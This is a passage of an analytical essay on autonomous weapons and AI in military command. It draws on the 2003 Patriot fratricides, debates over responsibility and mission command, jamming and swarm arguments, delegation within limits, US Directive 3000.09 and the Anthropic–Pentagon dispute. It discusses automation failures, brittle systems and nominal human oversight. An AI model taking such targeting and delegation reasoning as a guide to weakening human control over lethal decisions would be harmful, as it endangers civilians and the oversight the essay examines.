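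Most of the people who supply these figures benefit when the figures are impressive. The Star's *The killer robots are coming* (2026) explains that Ukraine wants to show Western partners that its outnumbered army can keep fighting, and to promote its arms industry. Manufacturers want orders, and brigades want equipment and recruits. Less flattering figures from the same people, such as Tencore's figure for daily losses or the officer's estimate of four failures in five, therefore deserve more weight. The growth in supply missions is also easier to believe than the stories of single battles, because it matches the army's purchases and what brigades say they do every day.

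Other armies may not get the same results. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* warns that NATO forces preparing to retake territory shouldn't automatically copy Ukrainian units defending an area. Ukraine's front moves slowly, so operators can learn a supply route and drive it repeatedly, with workshops a short distance behind. An army fighting abroad would have to bring its own spare parts, repair teams and communications. Operation Vivaldi suggests that robots can keep up with an advance, but that advance was small, covering an area equal to a square about 13 kilometres on each side.

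## Why do commanders object to full autonomy in command and control?

Operators steered Ukraine's robots, and officers decided where to send them. Full autonomy in command and control would also hand the officers' decisions to software at headquarters, which would read the reports, choose a plan, issue orders and change them during the battle without human supervision.

No army has announced that it runs a fully autonomous headquarters, so the objections rest mostly on what officers know about command and on experience with narrower systems. The most useful example is the American Patriot air-defence system, which has been able to select and fire at targets by itself since the 1980s. In 2003, Patriot missiles killed three airmen on their own side.

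### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the shot, while in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls asking an engineer about the origin of the rules behind the automatic mode, which came from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space.

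Little except warheads flies at those altitudes, and in a nuclear war a mistaken shot would hardly have mattered. Patriot covers lower airspace, where friendly aircraft also fly. John Hawley, a psychologist who later worked for the US Army Research Laboratory, took part in early studies that found Patriot's automatic mode unsuitable for use against ordinary aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use that mode.

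That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. The Army was pleased with the system and afterward reduced its crews' training and experience while encouraging them to trust the machine.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit's system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the unit to defend itself against such missiles, so it fired, killing both crew members.

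Commanders responded by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This was supposed to give them a second look before any shot.

In April, radar interference created a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the units below were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the pilot died.

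After the second shooting, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each shot now needed specific approval from the Air Force. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for that, so the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added checks to the firing process, and taught operators to question its classifications. But it didn't lengthen training much, and crews still changed jobs before they became fully proficient. Tests of later software upgrades produced similar incidents, particularly when events didn't follow the planned scenario.

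Both shootings began with a false classification, which counts against the automation. If the units had been in semi-automatic mode in April, returning the launchers to ready would not have fired a missile, though the crews would have had less chance of stopping a real ballistic missile.

But people were supervising the system both times. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that the head of air-defence artillery, Michael Vane, worried about his crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". More training would help, but he doubts it would be enough. People are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, and operators who no longer run the air battle themselves lose the practice they would need to take over.

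The shootings are therefore evidence against both the autonomy and the supervision, and especially against an arrangement in which the machine acts and a person has seconds to catch its mistakes. They are less relevant to a machine that waits for approval, or one that works alone where there are no friendly aircraft. Hawley still favours a high degree of automation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm human operators.

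His account is personal, because the Army had ignored his written warnings since 1992, but others also look beyond the crews for causes. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces such accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software. One case is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

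### Who answers for the result?

1. A commander can delegate authority but still has to answer for what subordinates do with it.
2. Answering for a result means explaining it, accepting blame and, if necessary, facing punishment.
3. Software can produce an explanation, but nobody can hold it to account in the other two ways.
4. If software makes every decision, no person made the decision that caused the harm.
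5. Therefore full autonomy leaves some wrongful harm for which nobody answers.

Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*. Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is one, because people design, approve and deploy every such system in a chain of decisions that leads to its use. A state could make the chain explicit with a rule that whoever activates the system answers for everything it does. Similarly, navies have long held captains responsible for collisions that happen while they are asleep.

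A rule that makes someone answerable for a machine's actions doesn't ensure that the blame is fair. After a Patriot system in automatic mode shot down the F-18, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The objection about accountability is strong when an officer can neither predict the software nor stop it in time, but much weaker when the officer knows what the machine can do and chooses to use it within those limits.

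### What an order leaves out

The wording of the tactical director's order didn't convey its purpose. A soldier at the launcher might have asked whether "ready" meant "fire", but the software had no way to request clarification.

1. No order covers everything that happens after a commander issues it.
2. A subordinate must sometimes depart from the wording in order to achieve the purpose.
3. Knowing when to do so requires an understanding of the purpose and of what the commander would accept.
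4. Machines lack that understanding.
5. Therefore a commander can't give a machine a mission and leave it to work out the rest.

The first two premises are the usual argument for mission command among people. They have to improvise because intelligence is never entirely accurate and communications often fail (Breaking Defense, 2019).

Commanders also check that their human subordinates understand the mission. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, describe two such checks. In a *confirmation briefing*, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a *back briefing*, they explain how they plan to carry it out, including routes, timings and risks, and the commander corrects them. A general-purpose model could give both briefings, and a commander could question it for as long as time allowed.

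In an April 2026 paper, Hepworth and colleagues go further and argue that machines can meet most of the principles of mission command. They revise ratings that Robert Bunker published in 2020 through the Association of the United States Army.

| Principle | Can machines meet it? Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, in the sense of functional confidence |
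| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |

They base the higher ratings on advances in AI and an invented story. In the story, a wounded soldier needs surgery, and enemy air defences rule out a flight. The commander tells an uncrewed vehicle to take the soldier to hospital, to put concealment before speed, and to send a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, receives a warning that the message hasn't got through, and takes the detour, which the commander approves afterwards.

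A good driver would do this too, but the vehicle does it because the story's writers decided it would. If the commander had set the 5 per cent limit because friendly artillery was about to shell the next valley, the vehicle, acting on the same initiative, would have driven the casualty into the shelling. A human driver might make the same mistake, though one who had attended the morning's briefing might remember the artillery plan.

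The table is best read as a list of things to test. "Yes" for risk acceptance means that a machine can calculate risks and keep within a limit, but in the story the commander decides how much danger the casualty should face. "Yes" for shared understanding is hard to check because, as Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has measured or even defined a machine's understanding.

The one firm "no", for mutual trust, may matter less than it seems. Trust among people rests on education and shared experience, according to a War on the Rocks commentary on American doctrine. A captain who departs from an order needs confidence that the colonel will support the decision, but a machine has no career to protect, so it doesn't need that confidence. Hepworth and colleagues think that one-way trust, from the commander to the machine, could be enough for a bounded mission. However, a captain who trusts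 the colonel will also admit a mistake or say that the plan is bad, and a commander would have to find out whether a model does the same.

### Sound decisions that collide

Two brigades each use software to plan the night's operations. One system sends a supply convoy along a quiet road. The other has detected enemy vehicles near the same road and schedules artillery fire on it. Each decision makes sense given the information its system had.

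1. Each system chooses well for its own task, using its own data.
2. Choices that are sound separately can conflict, or can provoke an enemy system into responding.
3. Machines can act on those choices before anyone notices the conflict.
4. Therefore a force of well-designed machines can do something that no commander would have chosen.

The number of possible conflicts grows quickly as systems are added. Ten systems form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so testing each system by itself leaves most possible conflicts unexamined. The F-18 shooting was partly caused by such a conflict. Keeping the launchers on standby was a sensible precaution, and automatic mode was a reasonable setting against ballistic missiles, but the combination meant that an order to prepare the launchers caused them to fire.

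Human-led units also endanger each other by mistake. Madison and colleagues describe how, at the battle of Nasiriyah in 2003, communications between Marine units and their air support broke down and an American A-10 aircraft attacked Marines. Within one army, software may be better than people at preventing such mistakes. Every system could post its plans to a shared schedule, and a program could compare a convoy's route with the artillery's targets in a fraction of a second. The program would catch only conflicts over things the schedule records, and it would depend on working communications.

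*Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) discusses a "flash war", in which action and reaction follow each other too fast for people to manage. Stock exchanges deal with a similar danger by halting trade for everyone when prices fall too far. Escalation between enemies is harder to prevent because an army can program its own systems to pause but not the enemy's, and an enemy that knew about the pause could attack during it.

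### Sudden failure

1. Designers fit a system to the situations they expect.
2. War produces other situations, and enemies create them on purpose.
3. Outside its design, a system may go on giving quick and confident answers that are badly wrong.
4. Therefore a headquarters that depends on it may fail all at once, when the situation is most dangerous.

Engineers call such systems *brittle*. A tired staff usually gets slower and makes more mistakes, which a commander can notice, but a brittle program may give no sign that anything has changed.

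Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, warn of a "fragility trap". An army automates its decisions to become faster than the enemy and judges the system mainly by its speed. The system is then well adapted to the war the army expected, but in an unexpected one it issues bad decisions faster than anyone can recognise them.

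They accept AI in headquarters but want systems that are *antifragile*, meaning that shocks make them better. Such a system would record what went wrong, prepare for something worse than the last shock, and keep spare capacity. Its owners would also deliberately give it small shocks. For instance, a headquarters could cut its own satellite link every week or feed its planning software false reports during an exercise.

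This is a good answer for shocks that an army can think of and survive, but it won't help with a failure that loses the war the first time it happens. People can also fail suddenly. Hawley found that drilling Patriot crews in fixed procedures had made them brittle in the same way as the software. General-purpose models should also be less brittle than the specialised programs that Simpson and colleagues had in mind.

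A staff that rarely plans may lose the ability to take over when the software fails. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, a 2025 article by two teachers at the US Army War College, cites a survey of 319 office workers who used generative AI, which found that their effort had shifted from solving problems to fitting the AI's answers into their work. One division operations officer told the writers that in a crisis it is often easier "to edit than create". An army that wants its staff as a fallback has to make them plan without the software regularly, even if some exercises go more slowly.

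### Testing for a war that hasn't happened

1. A commander should rely on a system only if there is good evidence that it will work.
2. Tests provide that evidence for conditions like those of the test.
3. Nobody can reproduce all the conditions that a war will bring.
4. A system that keeps learning is also no longer quite the system that passed the test.
5. Therefore nobody can give the required evidence for an adaptive system in command.

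Even without the problem of new conditions, showing that a system rarely fails dangerously takes many trials. If it completes *n* independent trials without a dangerous failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 decisions therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and testers must start again after a major software update. Simulators can run that many trials cheaply, but the results are reliable only to the extent that the simulated enemy behaves like a real one.

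An army can address the fourth premise by freezing the software during operations. The system would then learn only between operations, and testers would approve each new version. It would also adapt to the enemy more slowly.

The other difficulty also applies to human commanders, since nobody tests a general in every situation a war might produce. Armies select officers over decades, watch them in exercises and promote them on incomplete evidence. Madison and colleagues describe the US Army's Warfighter exercises, in which a headquarters fights a simulated battle against a live opponent who is free to do anything. A machine could go through the same exercises many more times than any general.

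Comparing models with officers somewhat understates the objection. Armies have seen how officers fail for centuries, and an officer who has done well in ten varied exercises has probably shown general competence. Ten good results from a model may show less, because it can fail in stranger ways. This is a reason to demand more evidence from machines than from people, but it doesn't show that no amount could be enough.

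*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) argues for concentrating on how well a team of people and machines adapts under uncertainty, rather than on the reliability of the model. That suits a headquarters where software advises a staff, but it gives little reason to trust full autonomy, where the team has no people.

### Aims that change

1. Armies fight for political aims, which governments choose.
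2. Those aims often change during a war, sometimes before anyone has written them down.
3. Software pursues the objective it has until somebody changes it.
4. Therefore an autonomous headquarters may win battles that its government no longer wants.

Simpson and colleagues argue that any headquarters has to know when starting a battle would be a disproportionate response, as well as how to win one. They doubt that anyone can turn this kind of strategic understanding into measures that software could optimise.

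Military Strategy Magazine illustrates the difficulty with a fictional scene. Software in an American headquarters detects what it identifies as a hostile drone swarm over the Baltics and recommends shooting, with 98.7 per cent confidence. The officer on duty hesitates, because shooting could start a wider war. The percentage is only a prediction about the drones, and whether destroying them is worth the risk depends on what NATO governments want at the time.

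In one respect, machines might be easier for politicians to control than generals are. A government could send a new objective to every headquarters at once, and the software would have no pride or reputation tied to the old one. Human commanders sometimes resist, as General Douglas MacArthur did when he publicly challenged the policy of keeping the Korean War limited. President Truman dismissed him in 1951.

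Officers often alert governments that an aim needs changing by reporting that a campaign is going badly or that too many people are dying. An autonomous headquarters would have to report such news without being asked. Instant obedience is also dangerous when an order is criminal, because software built only to obey would shell a city even where an officer could refuse. Developers could train it to refuse some orders, but the government would then have to decide which.

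### Does command need a kind of reasoning that AI lacks?

Some scholars believe AI is unsuited to command for a more fundamental reason than any of these. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Journal of Strategic Studies, 2023), Hunter and Bowen base their case on two kinds of inference.

*Induction* is predicting the next case from past ones. If an enemy moved bridging equipment to the river before each of its last eight crossings and does so again, it will probably cross. *Abduction* is inferring an explanation for a puzzling fact. If the equipment arrives in daylight without camouflage, perhaps the enemy wants it to be seen and plans to cross somewhere else.

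Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue that decisions in war require abduction, while machine learning relies on induction, which can't replace it. They conclude that more data and computing power won't help, and that AI will remain of limited use in both tactical and strategic command. The Modern War Institute article applies this argument to generative AI. It describes abduction as "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable" and predicts that models trained on existing knowledge will suppress new ideas.

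Current models are strong evidence against the claim that machines cannot reason abductively. To find a fault in a large program, a programmer notices something unexpected, guesses at a cause and checks the guess. This is abductive reasoning, and models now do it for hours at a time. Their recent mathematical proofs are also hard to explain as repetition of existing ideas. The Modern War Institute article concedes that generative tools appear to outperform people in creative tasks.

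How developers trained a model is not a reliable guide to what it can do. A model trained to predict text may learn to propose explanations because that text is full of people explaining things. Human planners also rely heavily on induction. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* describes analyzing an enemy's recent operations as part of the foundation of military intelligence.

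Hunter and Bowen could answer that a programmer can rerun the program after each guess, whereas a commander gets one battle against an enemy who is trying to mislead. This is a good reason to expect models to do worse in war than in programming. But the difficulty would then come from poor feedback and deception, which also make human commanders guess wrong, rather than from a kind of logic that models lack.

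In their notes, they call *undecidability* the biggest hurdle. A problem is undecidable if no program can solve every instance of it. They cite a 2019 proof that players of the card game Magic: The Gathering can construct positions where no program could always work out who will win. If that is true of a card game, it may well be true of war. But nobody has shown that people can solve undecidable problems either. Both people and programs can play well without solving every position, and an army likewise needs a commander who is right more often than the enemy's.

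A commentary in War on the Rocks takes almost the opposite view, that advanced AI should shape command decisions. It describes a risk that commanders may end up carrying out a machine's "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible strategies". If models become that good, Hunter and Bowen will have been wrong about AI's ability, and the problems of responsibility and political control will get worse. A government can't easily tell whether a strategy serves its aims if nobody understands it.

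### When senior leaders bypass junior commanders

Automation could also concentrate human control in too few hands. Simonetti, an Italian officer, and Tripodi fear that it will tempt generals and ministers to run small battles themselves, a change they compare to a coach turning into a chess player. Networks already let a distant headquarters see what a platoon sees. If software also does the analysis, a leader may feel able to do without the staff who used to advise and the junior commanders who used to decide.

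In France in 1940, the German 7th Panzer Division made many of its own decisions because its superiors lacked the technology to control it in detail. By contrast, when the US 1st Marine Division invaded Iraq in 2003, the entire chain of command could watch it advance, and the Marines kept their freedom to decide only because their superiors allowed it. In Afghanistan, the commander of the whole theatre often held the authority to approve a target, even when a squad or platoon carried out the operation.

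These cases show that technology makes close control possible, and the Afghan case shows that commanders sometimes use it. They don't show that automation was the cause, because a general worried about civilian deaths might want to approve each target whatever software was available. Automation was more clearly the cause after the Patriot shootings, when the Air Force reacted to an automation failure by moving every decision to fire up to its own controllers, who would often have been too slow to stop a ballistic missile.

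Simonetti and Tripodi also warn that political leaders may find it easier to start a war if they have an apparently all-knowing adviser and few soldiers at risk.

The same technology could help junior commanders instead. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, propose using AI to condense reports going up the chain of command and guidance coming down. They see the differences in what people know at each level as a strength of mission command. A captain would get the few facts that matter for the next hour, and a general would get a summary without enough detail to direct platoons.

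An army could reverse this proposal by giving the general access to every camera. Rules could prevent that, for example by reserving certain decisions for the captain and recording each time a superior overrides one. Better software won't produce those rules, because senior officers would have to write them to restrain their own temptation to interfere.

### Which objections could better technology remove?

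| Objection | What better technology could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Make the system predictable enough for blame to be fair | A person still has to answer |
| Intent | Interpret purposes and ask about gaps | Cases where commanders haven't decided what they want |
| Coordination | Find conflicts within one force | Escalation with an enemy's systems |
| Sudden failure | Cope with more surprises and signal doubt | Surprises that nobody thought to simulate |
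| Assurance | Run far more realistic trials | The next war will still differ from the trials |
| Political control | Carry out new aims quickly and report bad news | Somebody has to choose the aims |

The objections about intent, coordination, sudden failure and assurance are mostly claims about performance, so they can go out of date. The U.S. Army's *Leadership*, an opinion article written about a year after the Pentagon released its 2023 data and AI strategy, held that American AI had not advanced far enough to move from helping leaders decide to making decisions itself. That may have been right at the time, but it needs checking against each new generation of models. Any objections that remain also apply to human commanders, and the useful comparison is how often and how badly humans and AI systems fail.

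Responsibility and political control would still matter even if the machine never made a mistake, because they concern who is entitled to decide. But neither requires a person to approve every order. A government can choose the aims, and an officer can set limits, activate the system and answer for what it does. Within those limits, software could redirect convoys or reassign radars unsupervised. The argument for involving a person in each of those smaller decisions has to depend on how well the machine performs, and the experience of the Patriot crews shows that putting someone at the console doesn't by itself provide control.

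## Do speed, jamming and numbers force people out of the decision?

If a supervisor with only seconds to act provides little control, an army can give the supervisor more time or remove the supervisor. In *Letting Go of the Loop* (2018), John Heins, a US Air Force major studying at the Naval War College, argued for removal. He warned that American commanders will face better weapons than their own unless they take people out of the loop.

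Heins starts with an 1893 battle in which 300 British South African Police with five machine guns held off thousands of Matabele fighters in what is now Zimbabwe. European generals knew what machine guns had done in Africa but still sent infantry across open fields in the First World War. Heins thinks commanders who insist on approving every shot may repeat the generals' mistake.

His case rests on five claims:

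- Machines decide faster than people can approve.
- An enemy can track, jam or hijack a weapon's control link.
- Nobody can direct a thousand drones one at a time.
- People get overloaded and make mistakes.
- An enemy who is losing will automate killing, whatever the United States prefers.

### Speed

As an example of speed, Heins cites a Chinese company's mosquito killer, a vehicle on treads whose laser supposedly destroys 40 insects in a second. He argues that making a version to shoot down drones would only require scaling it up, though he admits in a footnote that he found no proof outside promotional material that the machine works.

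Missile defence is better evidence. A missile flying at 300 metres a second hits a ship five seconds after coming within the 1.5-kilometre range of the ship's gun. If an officer needs three seconds to read a screen and press a button, most of that time is gone. The officer therefore has to decide earlier, by switching the gun to automatic.

A tank crossing three kilometres of open ground at 10 metres a second takes five minutes, long enough for someone to study several pictures and ask a question. An enemy headquarters may stay in the same building for days. People therefore have time to approve each shot in most attacks on ground targets, but not against missiles, shells and some drones.

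Heins also makes a broader argument from the *OODA loop*, a fighter pilot's model of combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster can act before the other understands what is happening. But removing the person helps only if approval is the slow part. If finding a target takes six hours and approving the attack takes 30 seconds, full autonomy shortens the process by about 0.14 per cent.

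### Jamming and the last few hundred metres

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions but accepts that lost communications are the strongest operational reason for autonomy.

*Terminal guidance* is one way to keep an attack drone on target when it loses its link to the pilot. The pilot flies the drone by video until the target appears, then marks it on the screen. Software keeps the marked object in the centre of the camera's view and steers towards it, even if the link fails. If the pilot marks a truck from 600 metres away and the drone flies at 20 metres a second, the software flies the last 30 seconds. The link is especially likely to fail then, because the drone is descending behind hills and buildings and the enemy often puts jammers close to what they protect.

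In a 2025 paper for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that this kind of software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, one hit takes five to ten drones on average without the software and fewer than two with it. The estimate is rough, but even half that improvement would explain why both armies want the software.

With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target. The American directive would treat such a drone as semi-autonomous, like a homing missile. But a pilot without a link can't turn the drone away if a child walks up to the truck during the last 30 seconds. Artillery crews have the same problem once they have fired a shell.

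Software has to choose the target only if the link fails before a person has found one. An army that wants drones to hunt on their own in a jammed area must accept that software will choose their targets. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armed drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread.

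Cables, relay drones and attacks on the jammer can also keep a person in control, though each has drawbacks, so jamming makes autonomy attractive but not unavoidable. An attack drone can also abort its mission when it loses its link. That wastes a cheap machine, but if a missile defence aborts, the ship may be lost.

### How many machines can one person direct?

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2018 note, one person can watch about four or five separate systems at once, but can handle 80 or more if they form a swarm that acts as one.

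A common estimate in robotics helps explain the lower figure. If a robot can work for *N* seconds before it needs attention, and each interruption takes *I* seconds, one person can look after about *N*/*I* + 1 robots. If each robot works alone for 40 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can handle five. Raising the number to 80 would require each robot to work alone for 790 seconds. A swarm avoids this because the operator gives the whole group one instruction, such as to search a wood, and the software divides the wood among the drones.

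The higher figure is the number of machines, but the work of approving attacks depends on how many targets those machines find. If 80 drones find three vehicles, one person can check all three. If they find 80 vehicles in ten minutes, that person has 7.5 seconds for each. Eight people would have a minute for each, and an army could probably provide them, since a single drone strike in Ukraine now takes three to six people.

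Defenders have less choice, because the attacker decides how many drones to send. In January 2018, 13 drones carrying explosives attacked two Russian bases in Syria. The Russians stopped the attack, although three drones exploded when they hit the ground. Heins calculates that, at the same rate, 300 of 1,300 drones would have exploded, and calls this a highly successful attack. He seems to count drones that failed to reach their targets as successes. But his broader point is sound. If 1,300 drones arrive over ten minutes, the defenders have less than half a second for each, so nobody can approve every shot.

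### Human error and unrestrained enemies

Heins is right that giving people more information can make them worse at their jobs. He cites a NASA engineer who found that some control stations for remotely piloted aircraft had as many as nine screens, which were more likely to cause an error than prevent one. Software doesn't panic, and Heins adds that every copy of a trained program performs to the same standard, so an army can correct them all at once. But every copy also has the same faults.

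Tiredness and panic are good reasons to test whether a machine makes fewer mistakes, but they don't show that it does. Heins points to AI's success in weather forecasting, where human forecasters had more data than they could handle. Forecasting differs from military command, though, because forecasters find out every day whether they were right and don't face an enemy trying to deceive them.

Finally, he claims that an enemy may automate killing to act faster than American forces can respond, which would force the United States to do the same. The evidence in 2018 was thin. The Russian arms maker Kalashnikov had announced a fully automated weapon, but Heins found no report of its unveiling. China had called for a ban in 2016 and later moved towards "responsible use". The claim is more plausible now that Russia has fielded the V2U drone.

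If an enemy uses such drones, an army needs to shoot them down quickly, and it can do that with machines that attack only other machines. This doesn't mean the army must also let its own drones choose which people to kill. Showing that would require evidence that armies were losing battles because they waited for approval.

Heins recommends starting with defence and supporting an international ban on offensive autonomous weapons. But he writes that a swarm built to protect an aircraft carrier could, "with minimal reprogramming", disrupt flights from an enemy carrier instead, so inspectors would find it very hard to tell whether a country was obeying the ban.

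### Delegation within limits

Heins wants less autonomy than his title suggests. A person would still set the mission and its limits, and the weapon might listen for an abort code. It could use a receive-only antenna, so it would not give away its position by transmitting.

This is a form of *delegation within limits*, a middle position between approving every attack and letting a machine fight without restrictions. A person sets the type of target, the area, the duration and the conditions for stopping. The machine chooses and attacks individual targets within those limits.

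For example, a brigade expects about 20 enemy tanks to cross a farming valley at night, under heavy jamming. Most residents have left, but there may still be five tractors. The commander sends 40 attack drones with these instructions:

| Limit | Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Tanks only | Excludes people on foot and other vehicles |
| Area | A box 4 by 3 kilometres | Keeps the drones away from the nearest town |
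| Duration | 02:00 to 02:30 | Ends the attack even if nobody can recall the drones |
| Number | At most 12 attacks | Limits the damage if the software is wrong |
| Stopping conditions | Abort code, or loss of reliable positioning | Stops drones that commanders have recalled or that can't tell where they are |

Suppose tests in similar conditions show that the software recognises 90 per cent of tanks and mistakes 2 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. It should then recognise 18 of the 20 tanks. With five tractors present, it should mistake one for a tank about once in every ten such missions (5 × 0.02 = 0.1).

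If the commander extends the box to include a town with 500 civilian vehicles, the expected number of mistakes rises to about ten. The drones would then have about 28 apparent tanks to choose from. If they attacked 12 at random, about four would be civilian vehicles. The software is identical in both cases, so most of the difference comes from the commander's choice of area.

The other limits matter when the test results are wrong or the situation changes. If the enemy has learned to make tractors look like tanks, the drones can make at most 12 mistaken attacks instead of 40. If a ceasefire begins at 02:10 and jamming blocks the abort code, the attack can continue for at most 20 more minutes rather than all night.

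These instructions don't cover a tank crew trying to surrender or a family sheltering beside a tank. The commander could add conditions for both, but they would help only if a drone could recognise either situation in the dark. Delegation therefore works best against distinctive objects in places with few civilians. It works badly in an occupied house, because the commander can't define an area that contains the fighters but excludes the family.

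### Preparing for a lost link

The commander can choose *variable autonomy*, in which the division of work between people and machine changes during the mission as conditions change. While the link works, the valley drones could send pictures and wait for approval. If it fails, they could return, circle until it comes back or continue within the preset limits.

This keeps a person involved whenever possible, but it lets the enemy influence when the drones start acting alone. The enemy could leave a drone unsupervised by jamming its link, perhaps just after putting out decoys. A sensible rule would give the drones less freedom after they lose the link, for example by letting them attack only tanks that someone has already seen.

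Kate Devitt, an Australian philosopher, has proposed recording such decisions in *advance control directives*. She models them on advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. Commanders, lawyers and engineers would work out, without hurry, what a machine may do when events move too fast for them or when they lose contact with it. The commander who authorised the directive would be responsible for that decision.

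The comparison with medicine shows the advantage of deciding calmly beforehand, but it is imperfect. Patients decide about their own bodies, while commanders decide what may happen to other people. Doctors can also interpret a patient's wishes in a situation the patient never imagined, whereas a drone would have to interpret the commander's directive by itself or stop. An old directive may be dangerous too, because the residents who left the valley on Monday may be back by Thursday. An expiry time measured in hours would reduce that danger.

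### When approval becomes nominal

Critics of delegation often want a person to approve each attack, but that person may simply agree if the software has found the target, chosen the picture and recommended a strike. ARI calls this "rubber-stamping" and expects it when people are short of time and have learned to trust the machine. Someone who receives a request every ten seconds would have to make 2,880 decisions in an eight-hour shift.

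ARI proposes a law requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would exclude defensive systems that have to react quickly. The exclusion is necessary because the ship in the earlier example had only five seconds.

A minimum review time would stop the fastest rubber-stamping, but five seconds is too short to find out whether a building is still a school. Operators also need information from outside the machine's recommendation, the authority to refuse, and few enough requests to think about each one. An army could test whether operators really evaluate requests by secretly including known mistakes during exercises and counting how many they reject.

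By that test, delegation can involve more human judgement than approving each target. A commander who spends an hour setting limits for the valley may exercise more control than an operator who approves 12 pictures in a minute. But the commander has to judge in advance what the operator could have seen at the time. Where the link works and there are only a few targets, an army can have a commander set limits and an operator approve each target.

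### American rules and the dispute with Anthropic

The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 allows this kind of delegation if senior officials approve the weapon. Heins thought the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", already in the 2012 version, prevented the armed forces from relying on machine judgement. That reading was too strict, since the directive did not require a person to approve every attack. Heins also acknowledged that senior officials could grant exceptions to the directive's limits.

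In June the president ordered an update to the directive, due by 3 September. The 2023 version applies until the Pentagon replaces it. Tan argued in July that its definitions needed an update but not an overhaul. Congress requires the Pentagon to report any changes within 30 days.

The Pentagon is also setting up a command to bring together and improve military drone operations, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). By December, the project's leaders had set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command doesn't change what the directive permits, but it gives autonomous systems a powerful institutional supporter.

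Some members of Congress want to put limits into law, which a defense secretary couldn't rewrite. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would restrict the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. ARI also wants suppliers to document their systems' training data, known failures and appropriate uses before winning a contract. It argues that Congress should act before the armed forces depend on systems designed without such rules.

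The Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude was already in military use, also disputed who sets the limits. In a public statement in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, but said that current models were not reliable enough to run them, and offered to help the Pentagon improve their reliability.

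Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. But the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Parnell said it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, and the company sued in March.

The two sides therefore disagreed more about who could decide on later uses of Claude than about what the Pentagon should do with it in 2026. A limit in the contract would have held until Anthropic agreed to change it, whereas "all lawful purposes" would include whatever a future directive allowed. Both sides had a reasonable argument. The Pentagon's was that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how a country fights, and Anthropic's was that a manufacturer may refuse to sell a product for a use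 it considers unsafe. Amodei's objection depended on reliability, so better models could remove it, but the Pentagon would still object to a company veto.

### Britain and the UN talks

Britain has no definition of an autonomous weapon equivalent to the one in the American directive. Its 2022 defence AI policy opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase that leaves room for delegation within limits. Britain has also long argued that existing international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, is enough to regulate these weapons.

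States have discussed new rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) met for 30 days to draft elements of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

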